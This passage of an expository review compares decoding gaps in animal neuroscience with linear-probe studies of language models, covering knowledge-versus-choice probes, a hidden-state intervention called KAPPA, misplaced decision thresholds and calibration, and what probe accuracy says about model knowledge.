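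In the experiment, two monkeys saw a tilted grating and judged whether its tilt came from a narrow or a wide range. A tilt far from the middle in either direction suggests the wide range, so squaring helps here too. The researchers recorded from the primary visual cortex and compared predicted with actual choice correlations. For single responses, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.76 in one monkey and 0.80 in the other. It was 0.65 and 0.83 for squares, and 0.53 and 0.72 for products of two neurons' responses. The slopes were close to 1, and the researchers conclude that the monkeys' decoding was near-optimal.

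In a control analysis of the same data, the match remained when the researchers shuffled away the correlations in the neurons' internal noise. When they instead shuffled away the correlations caused by differences in tilt within each range, the match for squares and products almost disappeared, falling to between 0.04 and 0.11. This suggests the result mainly shows that the monkeys' choices depended on tilt in the right way. A monkey that estimated the tilt from a poorly weighted set of neurons and then applied the right rule might do nearly as well, because the overlap between the two ranges would cause most of its errors.

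### A bias that reveals broad pooling

Bad weights can also show up in behavior alone. Random noise makes an observer err in both directions, but reading neurons irrelevant to the task can bias every judgment in the same direction.

Putzeys, Bethge and colleagues (2012), in *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses*, found that visual noise can shift how fine a striped pattern, or grating, looks. They asked people to compare the fineness of two gratings, one in noise that contained patterns of every fineness and the other in noise with only coarse patterns or only fine ones. In coarse noise, a grating with 5.5 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the visual field looked as if it had 3.8, and in fine noise it looked as if it had 7.2.

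An ideal observer in this task would compare only the evidence for the two gratings that could appear. The filtered noise mostly excites neurons tuned to other frequencies, so it should barely affect that comparison. The researchers' model of the visual cortex reproduced the bias only when it averaged the evidence over about four octaves, a 16-fold range of frequencies.

A lack of information about fineness in the visual cortex seems unlikely to explain the bias. A version of the model that assumed this lack but read the signal precisely could roughly reproduce the bias, but it predicted that people would be worse at detecting gratings than they were. In noise with a four-octave gap around the grating's frequency, people could detect a grating at 1.3% contrast, close to the 0.8% they needed without noise. With noise at every frequency, they needed 10.3%.

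Putzeys and colleagues recorded no neurons, so the four-octave figure depends on their model. They also assumed that observers make no allowance for the filtered noise. An observer who allowed for it could read broadly and subtract its effect. Either way, people failed to use what they could have known about the task. The earlier studies that Putzeys and colleagues review disagree about how common this is. Some found that people weigh sensory responses by their reliability and relevance, and others found crude pooling.

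### One readout for many stimuli

Broad pooling makes more sense outside the laboratory, where a grating could have any frequency. *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the brain uses one set of weights for many stimuli, though weights tailored to each task would perform better.

A brain that reads out a signal in a way suited to varying color can look inefficient in an experiment that keeps color fixed. Suppose it judges tilt from two neurons. The first responds to both tilt and color, the second responds only to color, and as strongly as the first does, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A change in tilt raises the first neuron's response by 1. If color never changes, the best readout uses the first neuron alone and has a d-prime of 1. Subtracting the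 second neuron's response adds its noise and lowers the d-prime to 0.71, an efficiency of 50%. But if color varies enough to move both responses by a standard deviation of 2, the first neuron alone has a d-prime of only 0.45, while the subtraction, which cancels the effect of color, still gives 0.71.

Ni and colleagues tested their idea with two monkeys that watched two striped patches flash on and off until one patch changed its tilt. The change was one of five sizes, and the monkeys earned a reward for looking toward the patch that changed. A cue marked the patch that would change on 80% of trials. Electrodes recorded neurons in visual area V4.

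The researchers trained one decoder to separate the starting tilt from the middle-sized change, and another to predict whether the monkey would report a change. They scored both decoders on how well they identified the tilt. Cueing the patch substantially improved the choice-trained decoder but hardly affected the stimulus-trained one. The choice-trained decoder also tended to be less accurate on days when the neurons' noise was more correlated (the correlation between accuracy and shared noise was −0.38 in one monkey and −0.30 in the other). The stimulus-trained decoder's accuracy was not significantly related to shared noise.

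They also trained stimulus decoders on one, two, three or four sizes of change. The more sizes a decoder was trained on, the better it predicted the monkeys' choices when the middle-sized change appeared (correlation 0.44). The monkeys' weights therefore looked more like those of a general decoder than those of one trained on a single size.

However, the task explains part of this result. The monkeys couldn't know which of the five changes was coming, and all five earned a reward. The decoder trained on the middle-sized change had information that the monkeys lacked, so a general decoder matched their task better. Showing that the monkeys sacrifice accuracy for generality would require a long block with only one size of change, to see whether their weights become more specific.

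Ni and colleagues also varied only the tilt, although their hypothesis concerns stimuli that differ in many ways at once. They analyzed about 20 neurons at a time, and in their computer model of the visual cortex, cueing affected the general and specific decoders more similarly as the number of neurons grew.

A single general readout may depend on changes in the activity of the neurons it reads. An earlier study from the same laboratory swapped the choice-trained weights between attended and unattended trials. The decoder still did better on attended trials, which suggests that attention changes the neurons' activity to suit fixed weights.

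That arrangement may not hold throughout the brain. *Representational geometry of perceptual decisions in the monkey parietal cortex* (Okazawa, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) compared activity during judgments of motion and of faces. The activity pattern that tracked the decision rotated between tasks, so the best weights for reading it changed too. Any later stage that used the same weights for both tasks would read the decision badly in at least one of them.

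### Correlations that help the next stage

Some readouts that seem bad may be the best that real neurons can do. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews recordings from mouse cortex in which noise correlations reduced the information a decoder could extract but were stronger on trials where the mice chose correctly.

Panzeri and others explained this in 2021 with a statistical model of each choice. The mice were more likely to choose according to the stimulus decoded from their neurons when those neurons' responses were more correlated, meaning that different groups of neurons indicated the same stimulus on a single trial.

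Less information can lead to better choices, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that without correlations, a decoder is right on 75% of trials and the mouse follows the decoded answer on 80%. The mouse will be right on 65% of trials, including those where it ignores a wrong answer. If correlations lower the decoder's accuracy to 72% but raise the share of trials on which the mouse follows it to 90%, the mouse will be right on about 68%.

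Koren and Panzeri trace the effect to the short time a neuron's membrane retains its input. Spikes that arrive together can make the neuron fire, while the effects of the same spikes spread over a longer period may fade before they add up. In an extreme version, a neuron fires only when both of its inputs spike in the same hundredth of a second. In each window of that length, each input spikes with a probability of 10% for one stimulus and 5% for the other. The table shows d-primes for spike counts over one second.

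| Correlation between the inputs | D-prime from all input spikes | D-prime from the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Correlation reduces the information in the input but increases the information that is transmitted, which is called the *encoding-transmission trade-off*. With only two inputs, transmission keeps improving as the correlation rises. In the more realistic model that Koren and Panzeri describe, moderate correlations similar to those in real cortex are best. They also cite evidence that correlations are weaker in sensory areas than in areas involved in decisions, as one would expect if encoding takes priority in sensory areas.

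A researcher's decoder can add up spikes over a whole second, so its accuracy reflects the middle column, while the animal has to work with the last column. The gap between them would come from the limits of the receiving neuron, so new weights could not remove it.

The behavioral evidence is less secure than the mechanism. If the decision fed back to the neurons, their activity would also correlate across neurons and with the choice. Results from the visual cortex also conflict. Ni and colleagues list many studies in which correlations fell as performance improved. But in *Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance* (Koren, Lochmann and colleagues, 2016), monkeys that judged whether two successive images differed in rotation had higher correlations in their visual cortex when they answered correctly. Both findings could be right if the shared noise ran in different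 directions.

This trade-off gives no reason to expect a gap in a language model. The unembedding step adds up all the coordinates of a hidden state at once, so their effect doesn't depend on whether they arrive together.

### Separate probes for the right answer and the model's choice

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) compared the equivalents of a stimulus axis and a choice axis in language models. They trained one linear probe, the *knowledge probe*, to identify the right option from the hidden state just before the model answers, and another, the *prediction probe*, to identify the option the model would choose. They presented each question with its options in several orders and used the prompt format that gave the most balanced answers, so a preference for, say, the first option shouldn't explain much of the difference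 between the probes.

The table shows how many percentage points the knowledge probe gained over the model's own answers on some of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: own accuracy | Probe's gain | Qwen2.5 7B: own accuracy | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |
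| BBH-Algorithmic (logic puzzles) | 45.1% | +5.5 | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 75.7% | 0.0 | 72.3% | −0.3 |

On MMLU-STEM, Llama got nearly half the questions wrong, yet the knowledge probe matched the model's answer 91% of the time. The probe mostly reproduced the model's mistakes, even though it was trained to predict the correct answers. If the hidden state held better answers to these questions, this linear probe couldn't decode them.

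On the benchmarks with the largest disagreements, the two probes used very different directions. A probe for four options uses up to three independent directions, which together form a *subspace*. Park and colleagues compared the two subspaces by their *principal angles*, which are 0 degrees for shared directions and 90 degrees for perpendicular ones. The average angle was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the late layers. They conclude that the model represents the right answer but sends it along a different route from its choice.

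An angle near 90 degrees between the knowledge and choice subspaces is weak evidence that the readout weighs knowledge badly. In a space with about 4,000 coordinates, two randomly chosen subspaces are 88.7 degrees apart on average, and estimation error also pushes measured angles toward 90 degrees. The angle could be compared with the one between two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the questions. If those probes were also nearly perpendicular, estimation error could explain the angle between knowledge and choice.

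The two probes' outputs differed much less than their directions did. Park and colleagues measured how similarly the two subspaces arranged the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. As in the two-unit example, perpendicular weights can give related outputs when the coordinates vary together.

Across eight benchmarks, Llama's angle was larger where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.976. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.619, which was not statistically significant. Some correlation is almost guaranteed because the prediction probe imitates the model. If the prediction probe's weights are close to the knowledge probe's, the model and the knowledge probe will usually choose the same option.

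### What realigning the two does

Park and colleagues then changed the hidden states with a method called *KAPPA*. Let *k* be the knowledge probe's scores for the options, *p* the prediction probe's scores, and *W* the matrix of the prediction probe's weights. Ignoring the probes' constant terms, KAPPA replaces the hidden state *h* with

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(αk − p).

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal α times the knowledge probe's. It changes nothing perpendicular to the prediction subspace. With α = 1, the two sets of scores would match, but the main experiments used α = 30 when changing one layer and α = 10 when changing several, so KAPPA also amplified the knowledge probe's preferences. The table gives results for changes to six layers.

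| Model and benchmark | Own answers | After KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8k | 63.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

KAPPA closed 86% of Llama's gap on TruthfulQA but only a quarter of Qwen2.5's. The prediction subspace clearly affects the answer, but later layers in Qwen2.5 must also use other information. The prediction subspace was 65 to 70 degrees from the answer tokens' unembedding rows, so its effect isn't only a direct change to those tokens' logits.

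In the last row, Qwen3 14B was more accurate on GSM8k than its knowledge probe, and KAPPA made it worse. Changing only one layer lowered its accuracy further, to 53.0%. KAPPA pushes a model's answers toward the probe's, whether or not the probe is right, so a rise in accuracy shows that the probe had better answers. Those answers may come as much from the labels used to train the probe as from the model's knowledge.

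### Knowledge or the benchmark's answer pattern

The probe may have learned what right answers on a particular benchmark tend to look like. On TruthfulQA, the tempting wrong answer is often a popular belief, so a probe could do well by choosing the more cautious or less familiar claim. The hidden state only needs to encode which claim that is. Training on ordinary text would not teach the model to answer this way, because popular beliefs are usually true there.

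The pattern of gains fits this explanation. They are largest on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where right answers share recognizable features, and almost zero on three benchmarks of scientific and medical knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest instead that a bias toward definite answers overrides the information models encode. That could produce the same pattern, since a noncommittal answer is seldom correct on the science questions.

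BBQ gives some support to both explanations. About half of its questions don't provide enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option on only 13% to 27% of questions, while the knowledge probes chose it on 38% to 51%. The probes were right 78% to 89% of the time, whereas always choosing "undetermined" would be right only about half the time. They must therefore have detected which questions lacked the information, which means Llama's hidden states contained a useful signal that its answers didn't reflect. But the probes were also trained on thousands of labels showing that a missing fact calls for "undetermined", while Llama had to infer that policy from the prompt.

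Tests on other benchmarks don't settle what the probes learned. Probes trained on one benchmark were often of little use on another. Using TruthfulQA's probes on BBQ-Age did increase agreement by 5.7 points, even though the answer symbols and the number of options differed. That improvement can't come from a rule tied to particular symbols, but cautious answers tend to be correct on both benchmarks, so the probes could have learned to favor caution.

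Park and colleagues also applied KAPPA to one layer of Qwen2.5 while it answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words. Accuracy rose 2.5 points, from 41.7% to 44.2%. The same one-layer change gained 1.8 points with multiple choice, so the effect doesn't depend on having options to choose from. It is odd that scores for options 1 to 4 help when there are no options. A comparison with random changes of the same size would test whether the content of those scores matters.

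A classifier trained only on the wording of the options, or a probe on another model's hidden states, would test the rival explanation more directly. So would new questions on which the popular belief is true. Until someone runs these tests, the 20-point gain on TruthfulQA is poor evidence that the models knew the answers to another fifth of the questions.

### Whether a general-purpose readout explains the gap

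A language model uses the same unembedding matrix for every prompt, so the matrix is a general readout in the strictest sense. A probe fitted to one benchmark is more like Ni and colleagues' specific decoder. It should have some advantage on that benchmark but transfer poorly to others, as Park and colleagues' probes often did.

But fixed weights at the last step need not hurt performance. Earlier layers can turn the hidden state so that it lines up with the right answer's row of weights, much as attention seems to change the responses of a monkey's neurons to suit a fixed readout. How much performance suffers depends on how well those layers have learned to do this for the task. In Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, the last step used about 57% of the information that a probe could extract, which suggests that the learning can be quite incomplete.

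In animals, the general readout is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. In language models, it plausibly accounts for gaps of a few points. It explains the largest gaps less well, because they appear where the probe could also have learned an answer pattern from its labels.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training a single knowledge probe on all but one of the four-option benchmarks and testing it on the remaining one. If the probe's lead disappeared, that would mean the original probes had benefited from fitting one task at a time. But if it remained, on a benchmark where caution doesn't improve the score, that would mean the hidden state carries a general signal for the right answer and the model gives it too little weight.

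## Decision thresholds that hide a good signal

A brain or model can weigh its signal perfectly and still perform at chance if its decision threshold is so badly placed that it gives the same response almost every time. In the two-unit example, an observer that reads only the first unit has a d-prime of 1. The table shows the effect of moving its threshold from the best position in the direction that favors YES.

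| Threshold's distance from the best position | YES when YES is right | YES when NO is right | Correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1 standard deviation | 93% | 69% | 62% | 0.76 |
| 2 standard deviations | 99% | 93% | 53% | 0.76 |
| 3 standard deviations | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 0.76 |

Better readout weights hardly help an observer whose decision threshold is badly misplaced. With the threshold two standard deviations from its optimal position, even the best linear decoder, which has a d-prime of 1.67, gets only 56% right. The weaker readout gets 53% right with the same misplaced threshold, and moving the threshold to the optimal position would raise that to 69%.

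### Response bias and lapses

A *response bias* is a tendency to favor one response whatever the stimulus. Researchers measure it by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to z-scores and averaging them. If the threshold is two standard deviations from its unbiased position, the z-scores might be 2.5 and 1.5. Their average, 2, is the size of the bias, and their difference, 1, is the correct d-prime. Comparing d-prime instead of percent correct therefore removes the effect of a fixed bias.

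A moving threshold is harder to correct for. Suppose the same observer's threshold is two standard deviations too low on half the trials and two too high on the rest. Over all trials, the hit rate is 53% and the false-alarm rate is 47%. The usual calculation gives no bias and a d-prime of 0.15, as if the observer had almost no information. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, an analysis of choices by 152 rats, found that the rats' thresholds shifted depending on earlier trials, to varying degrees.

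*Lapses* are errors that happen even when the stimulus is obvious. Researchers allow for them by adding two numbers, γ and λ, to the curve that relates a stimulus *x* to the chance of a response:

chance of responding "high" = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((x − μ)/σ).

Here μ is the threshold and σ the noise. The subject responds "high" to an obviously low stimulus with probability γ, and "low" to an obviously high one with probability λ. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, fitted such curves to the choices of 17 rats that judged whether clicks, flashes or both came faster than 12.5 times a second. γ and λ, the lapse rates, summed to 0.21 for clicks, 0.17 for flashes and 0.06 for both together.

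With lapses as common as those for clicks, a rat with a perfect internal signal would still be wrong about 10% of the time, and its responses would imply a d-prime of only 2.5. A decoder that always picks the more likely answer has no lapses, so it could beat the rat without having any more information.

These results don't fit well with the common explanation that lapses come from inattention. On some trials, Pisupati and colleagues paired informative clicks with flashes at 12 per second, an uninformative rate. A rat can't tell these trials from ordinary ones without paying attention, so if inattention caused the lapses, they should be equally frequent on both. But the rats lapsed more when the flashes were uninformative. Pisupati and colleagues propose that an unsure rat sometimes tries the less promising response to find out whether it is rewarded. In support of this, changing the reward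 for one response affected only the lapses involving that response. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports a similar pattern in monkeys, whose rewards influenced their next choice most in the sessions with the most lapses.

### Mice that do better without rewards

Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues trained 14 mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and hold back after another (*Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, 2019). Each day, they removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials, so no reward was available. The table shows how the mice behaved between trials 1,500 and 2,000.

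| | Licked after the rewarded tone | Licked after the other tone | Average d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube present | 96% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Tube removed | 93% | 19% | 2.46 |

When the tube returned, d-prime fell back to 0.53. The seven mice followed throughout training took about 4,700 trials to reach expert performance with rewards, but only about 1,800 without them. Rats and two ferrets showed the same pattern on other tasks. Mice that had to press a lever also showed it, although they could not see a tube until they earned water, so the tube itself did not trigger the extra responses.

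A threshold shift doesn't seem to explain the table at first sight. A shift large enough to cut wrong licks from 82% to 19% would also have cut correct licks from 96% to about 48%, but they fell only to 93%. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues modeled the data, a threshold shift fitted less well than a change in the strength of the inhibition that holds back licking.

The simpler explanation could still hold, however, if the mice had occasional lapses. If they failed to lick on 4% of trials for some unrelated reason, their hit rate could never exceed 96%, however good their signal. A threshold shift of about two standard deviations would then fit these averages.

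*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that removing feedback changes people's bias. Sixty volunteers learned by trial and error which of 12 unfamiliar figures to press a button for. A correct press earned two cents, a wrong one cost two cents, and not pressing had no consequence. In blocks without feedback, wrong presses fell by 15 percentage points and correct presses by 8, and d-prime rose by 0.47. In the model that best fitted these choices, removing feedback changed only people's general tendency to press, not how strongly their choices depended on what they had learned.

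D-prime can rise in this way because it assumes bell-curve noise, while choices in Kurtenbach and colleagues' model follow a curve with heavier tails. Ordinary learning may also have contributed, since each block came after the rewarded trials used for comparison. But the improvement was much smaller in people than in mice, so the explanation may not apply to both.

Although it reduces accuracy, a low threshold for responding makes sense early in both tasks, because only a response can bring a reward or reveal what a stimulus means. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that licking after both tones earned the mice the most water at that stage.

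Both studies measured behavior without a neural decoder, but they are relevant to the gap between what can be decoded from neurons and what animals do. Other researchers have seen neurons in the mouse visual cortex become more sensitive to trained stimuli well before behavior improved. Kuchibhotla and colleagues suggest that unrewarded trials might have shown behavior improving as early as the neurons did. If so, part of the gap in animals that are still learning comes from testing them while rewards are available.

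### A language model that always answers YES

The clearest case of a misplaced threshold in a language model comes from the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. Half of its 1,200 conclusions follow from their premises, and the other half differ from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually a negation. In 27 cases, the change only swaps two parts of the sentence, so the words stay almost the same.

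Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while the probe's AUC was 0.964. The model's own logit margin, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.887. The margin was therefore usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above the threshold for YES in every case, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

The model is biased toward the word YES more than toward accepting conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues reversed the question, so that YES was the correct answer for invalid conclusions, the model still mostly answered YES. It answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were for invalid conclusions, where NO was now wrong.

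Subtracting one fixed number from every margin corrected the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.0% on logical structures held out from the fitting. The d-prime along the model's own readout direction is 1.72, which predicts 80.5% accuracy at the best threshold, so the misplaced threshold explains nearly all of the loss between margin and answer. The probe got 89.8% right, so the threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between model and probe. The other nine reflect the model's less efficient readout and anything the probe gained from its labels.

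Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, which the prompt did not mention. An older calibration method (Zhao et al., 2021) estimates a model's preference for each answer word by replacing the question's content with a meaningless placeholder. It reached only 55.9% here, and its estimate shifted by two standard deviations when the placeholder changed.

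Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted number. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 trials in this comparison. The examples also changed the order of the margins somewhat (the rank correlation was 0.79), so they did more than shift every margin equally, but this reordering hardly improved discrimination.

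Villuri and colleagues also varied the question's wording, the answer words and their order across five models, for 90 combinations in all. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved farther from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model whose margins all fall on one side of the threshold must score 50%. The margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, which is better evidence that the threshold was hiding a good signal. The right correction also depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one wording gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another wording whose bias differed by two standard deviations.

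The bias existed before instruction training. Before that training, Qwen3-0.6B had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold and answered YES nearly every time.

### What changes in larger models

The threshold problem had disappeared by 4 billion parameters, but another one appeared at 8 billion.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
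| Accuracy, choosing the higher of the two logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free answers were worse because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO and were scored as wrong. Anyone who compared only the free answers with a probe would have found a gap of about ten points and might have mistaken it for hidden knowledge.

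The readout direction also improved with size. At 4 billion parameters, d-prime was no longer lower along the model's own direction than along the probe's (both were 3.74). The probe was still slightly more accurate, at 95.0% compared with 93.2%. It corrected about 52 of the model's 82 errors, but it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

Some of the probe's signal comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sound implausible by themselves. For conclusions that differed only in who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model also uses the premises. This check covered only probes, and plausibility may contribute to the margin's AUC too.

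### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

For a model whose answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Read or change the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None of these |

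The second task tests whether this method can also give a null result. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges whether a statement about its final position is true. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500.

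Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or three steps, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

On the shorter paths, most of the recoverable information was missing from the margin, which is closer to concealment than to miscalibration. Villuri and colleagues instead treat this as a small version of the logic result. If the signals follow bell curves, the margin's AUC of 0.587 allows only about 56% correct at the best threshold, while the probe's 0.704 allows about 65%. The margin's efficiency relative to the probe is then about 17%, compared with 57% on the logic task. A model with 1.7 billion parameters fits the threshold explanation better, since its maze accuracy rose from 52.5% to 70.9% with a fitted threshold.

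Arbitrary answer labels produced a failure outside the three cases. The researchers told models to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving a threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, so accuracy stayed at about 50% after calibration. The model could evidently tell which conclusions followed but assigned them the wrong letters.

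The scheme also can't identify a probe that supplies the answer itself, because a high probe AUC with an uninformative margin would look like concealment. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They corrected the threshold by adjusting the output or the prompt, and did not trace the bias to particular activations.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

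In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave nine models questions about invented worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 of these questions, linear probes were right at least 97% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53%, a gap of about 50 points.

Ding and Zhang don't give an AUC for the logit margin, but the number of YES answers allows a partial check. The correct answer was YES for 47.5% of the questions. Two models answered YES every time, so a misplaced threshold could be hiding a good signal in them. Qwen2.5-7B answered YES 70% of the time. If its margin had been as informative as Qwen3-0.6B's on the logic task, it would have been right about 75% of the time. It was right 50% of the time, which implies a d-prime close to zero, so moving the threshold would have helped very little.

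In another test, Ding and Zhang fitted a slope and threshold to this model's margins. A cutoff about six units below zero separated the calibration items perfectly, but they dismissed the resulting rise in YES answers as an artifact of shifting the threshold. Yet a misplaced threshold would produce this pattern of perfect separation at a cutoff far from zero. They scored the test by the share of YES answers, so any shift toward YES would have looked like an improvement. The margin's AUC on a balanced set of questions would show whether it distinguishes correct YES answers from correct NO answers, regardless of the threshold.

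The probe's accuracy is also doubtful evidence that the model encodes the answer. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on pairs of questions that asked whether A causes B and whether B causes A, and they acknowledge that its labels partly matched the form of the question. On ordinary causal questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4. Validity in the logic task was barely decodable that early, so the causal probe may have detected something much simpler than the answer. Probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy on others.

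On stricter test items that separate causation from correlation, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both always right, so there was no gap between decoding and behavior to explain.

Ding and Zhang also tried to show that the hidden state can produce the right answer. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they replaced the last layer's state with one from a question it got right. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for a state from a random question. But the next token depends only on that final state, so replacing it brings in the other question's answer and doesn't show what the original state contained.

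Changing the answer format gives better evidence that the models had useful information. Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time when choosing between "A causes B" and "B causes A". The correct option was always first, so a preference for the first option may have helped. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the model chose the first option less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes, A causes B" and "No, A does not cause B". The model may have taken the yes-or-no question to be about the real world and the choice between directions to be about the story.

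A probe artifact therefore probably explains much of the 50-point gap. A threshold may explain why some models always said YES, but the experiments don't show whether a poor readout direction contributes.

### Answer scores that collapse onto one label

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, separate the threshold from the rest of the gap more clearly. The answer to each of their logic problems is true, false or unknown. They score each option by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, including a closing tag. On 1,000 problems with unfamiliar wording, Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" the highest score 999 times and was right on a third of the problems.

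The researchers then added one fixed number to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They chose the numbers on separate, unlabeled problems so that each answer would come up about a third of the time. This is how the correction worked on a problem whose answer is true:

| Answer | Original score | Added number | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | 3.25 | −2.64 |
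| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |
| False | −6.18 | 1.55 | −4.63 |

The next table compares this correction with other readouts on the same 1,000 problems. The probe uses the hidden state just before the answer, and the answer-word logits are the model's own scores for the answer words at that position.

| Accuracy | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer score | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
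| Full answer score, corrected | 38.1% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Answer-word logits | 33.3% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| Probe | 66.1% | 77.4% | 83.0% |

The two numbers recover 27 of the 50 points between the full answer score and the probe's score for the largest model, but only 5 of 33 for the smallest. Twenty-five unlabeled problems were enough to get most of the benefit in the two larger models. Balancing the answers doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because shuffling the corrected answers among the problems would bring accuracy back to about a third. The method assumes that the three answers are equally common, which was true of these tests but often won't be elsewhere.

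The rest of the gap could come from a poor readout direction or from the probe's training on 2,000 labeled problems. A classifier that used only the words got 38% on the reworded problems, so simple wording cues don't explain the probe's 83%. But the probe got 97% on problems worded like its training examples, so some of what it learned was specific to that wording.

Yan and colleagues report the answer-word logits only as accuracies, which depend on both signal quality and threshold placement. Applying the two-number correction to those logits as well would show how much of the remaining gap a fixed bias explains. They attribute the loss at this step to a mismatch between the unembedding matrix and the direction that encodes the answer, which is plausible but should be checked with this correction.

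The correction also helped models from other families on another benchmark, ProofWriter, raising OLMo-2-1B from 36% to 57% and Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 48%. Pythia-12B stayed at about 34%, although a probe got 65%. That gap is consistent with concealment, but also with a probe that learned to solve some of the problems itself.

### Which other gaps a threshold could explain

A fixed bias could explain part of the gap in Khoshnoodi and Bargal's video task, where the models tended to answer "fifteen" or "eighteen" almost regardless of the clip. Fitting one bias term for each possible count, without changing any weights, would show how much of the gap it explains. The same test would work for Park and colleagues' stereotype questions, where Llama chose "undetermined" too rarely.

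A misplaced threshold for accepting answers can't explain the gap in factual knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because their measure, *K*, depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked.

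## Whether a probe's accuracy measures what the model knows

Concluding that a model "knows" an answer because a probe can find it combines four claims. An answer is *decodable* if a classifier trained on labeled hidden states can predict it from new ones. The model *represents* the answer if part of its state stands for that answer in its own processing. It *uses* the answer if changing that part changes its response. People disagree about what else *knowing* the answer requires, in humans as well as in models.

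Even if a probe can decode information from a model's activations, those activations may not affect the model's output. In the vision network that counted shapes, for example, probes could read the count from final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer.

The vocabulary also varies between authors. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call all decodable information "represented" and the part that later stages use "computationally implicated". Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, count a state as a representation only if it plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

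### The decoder's dictum

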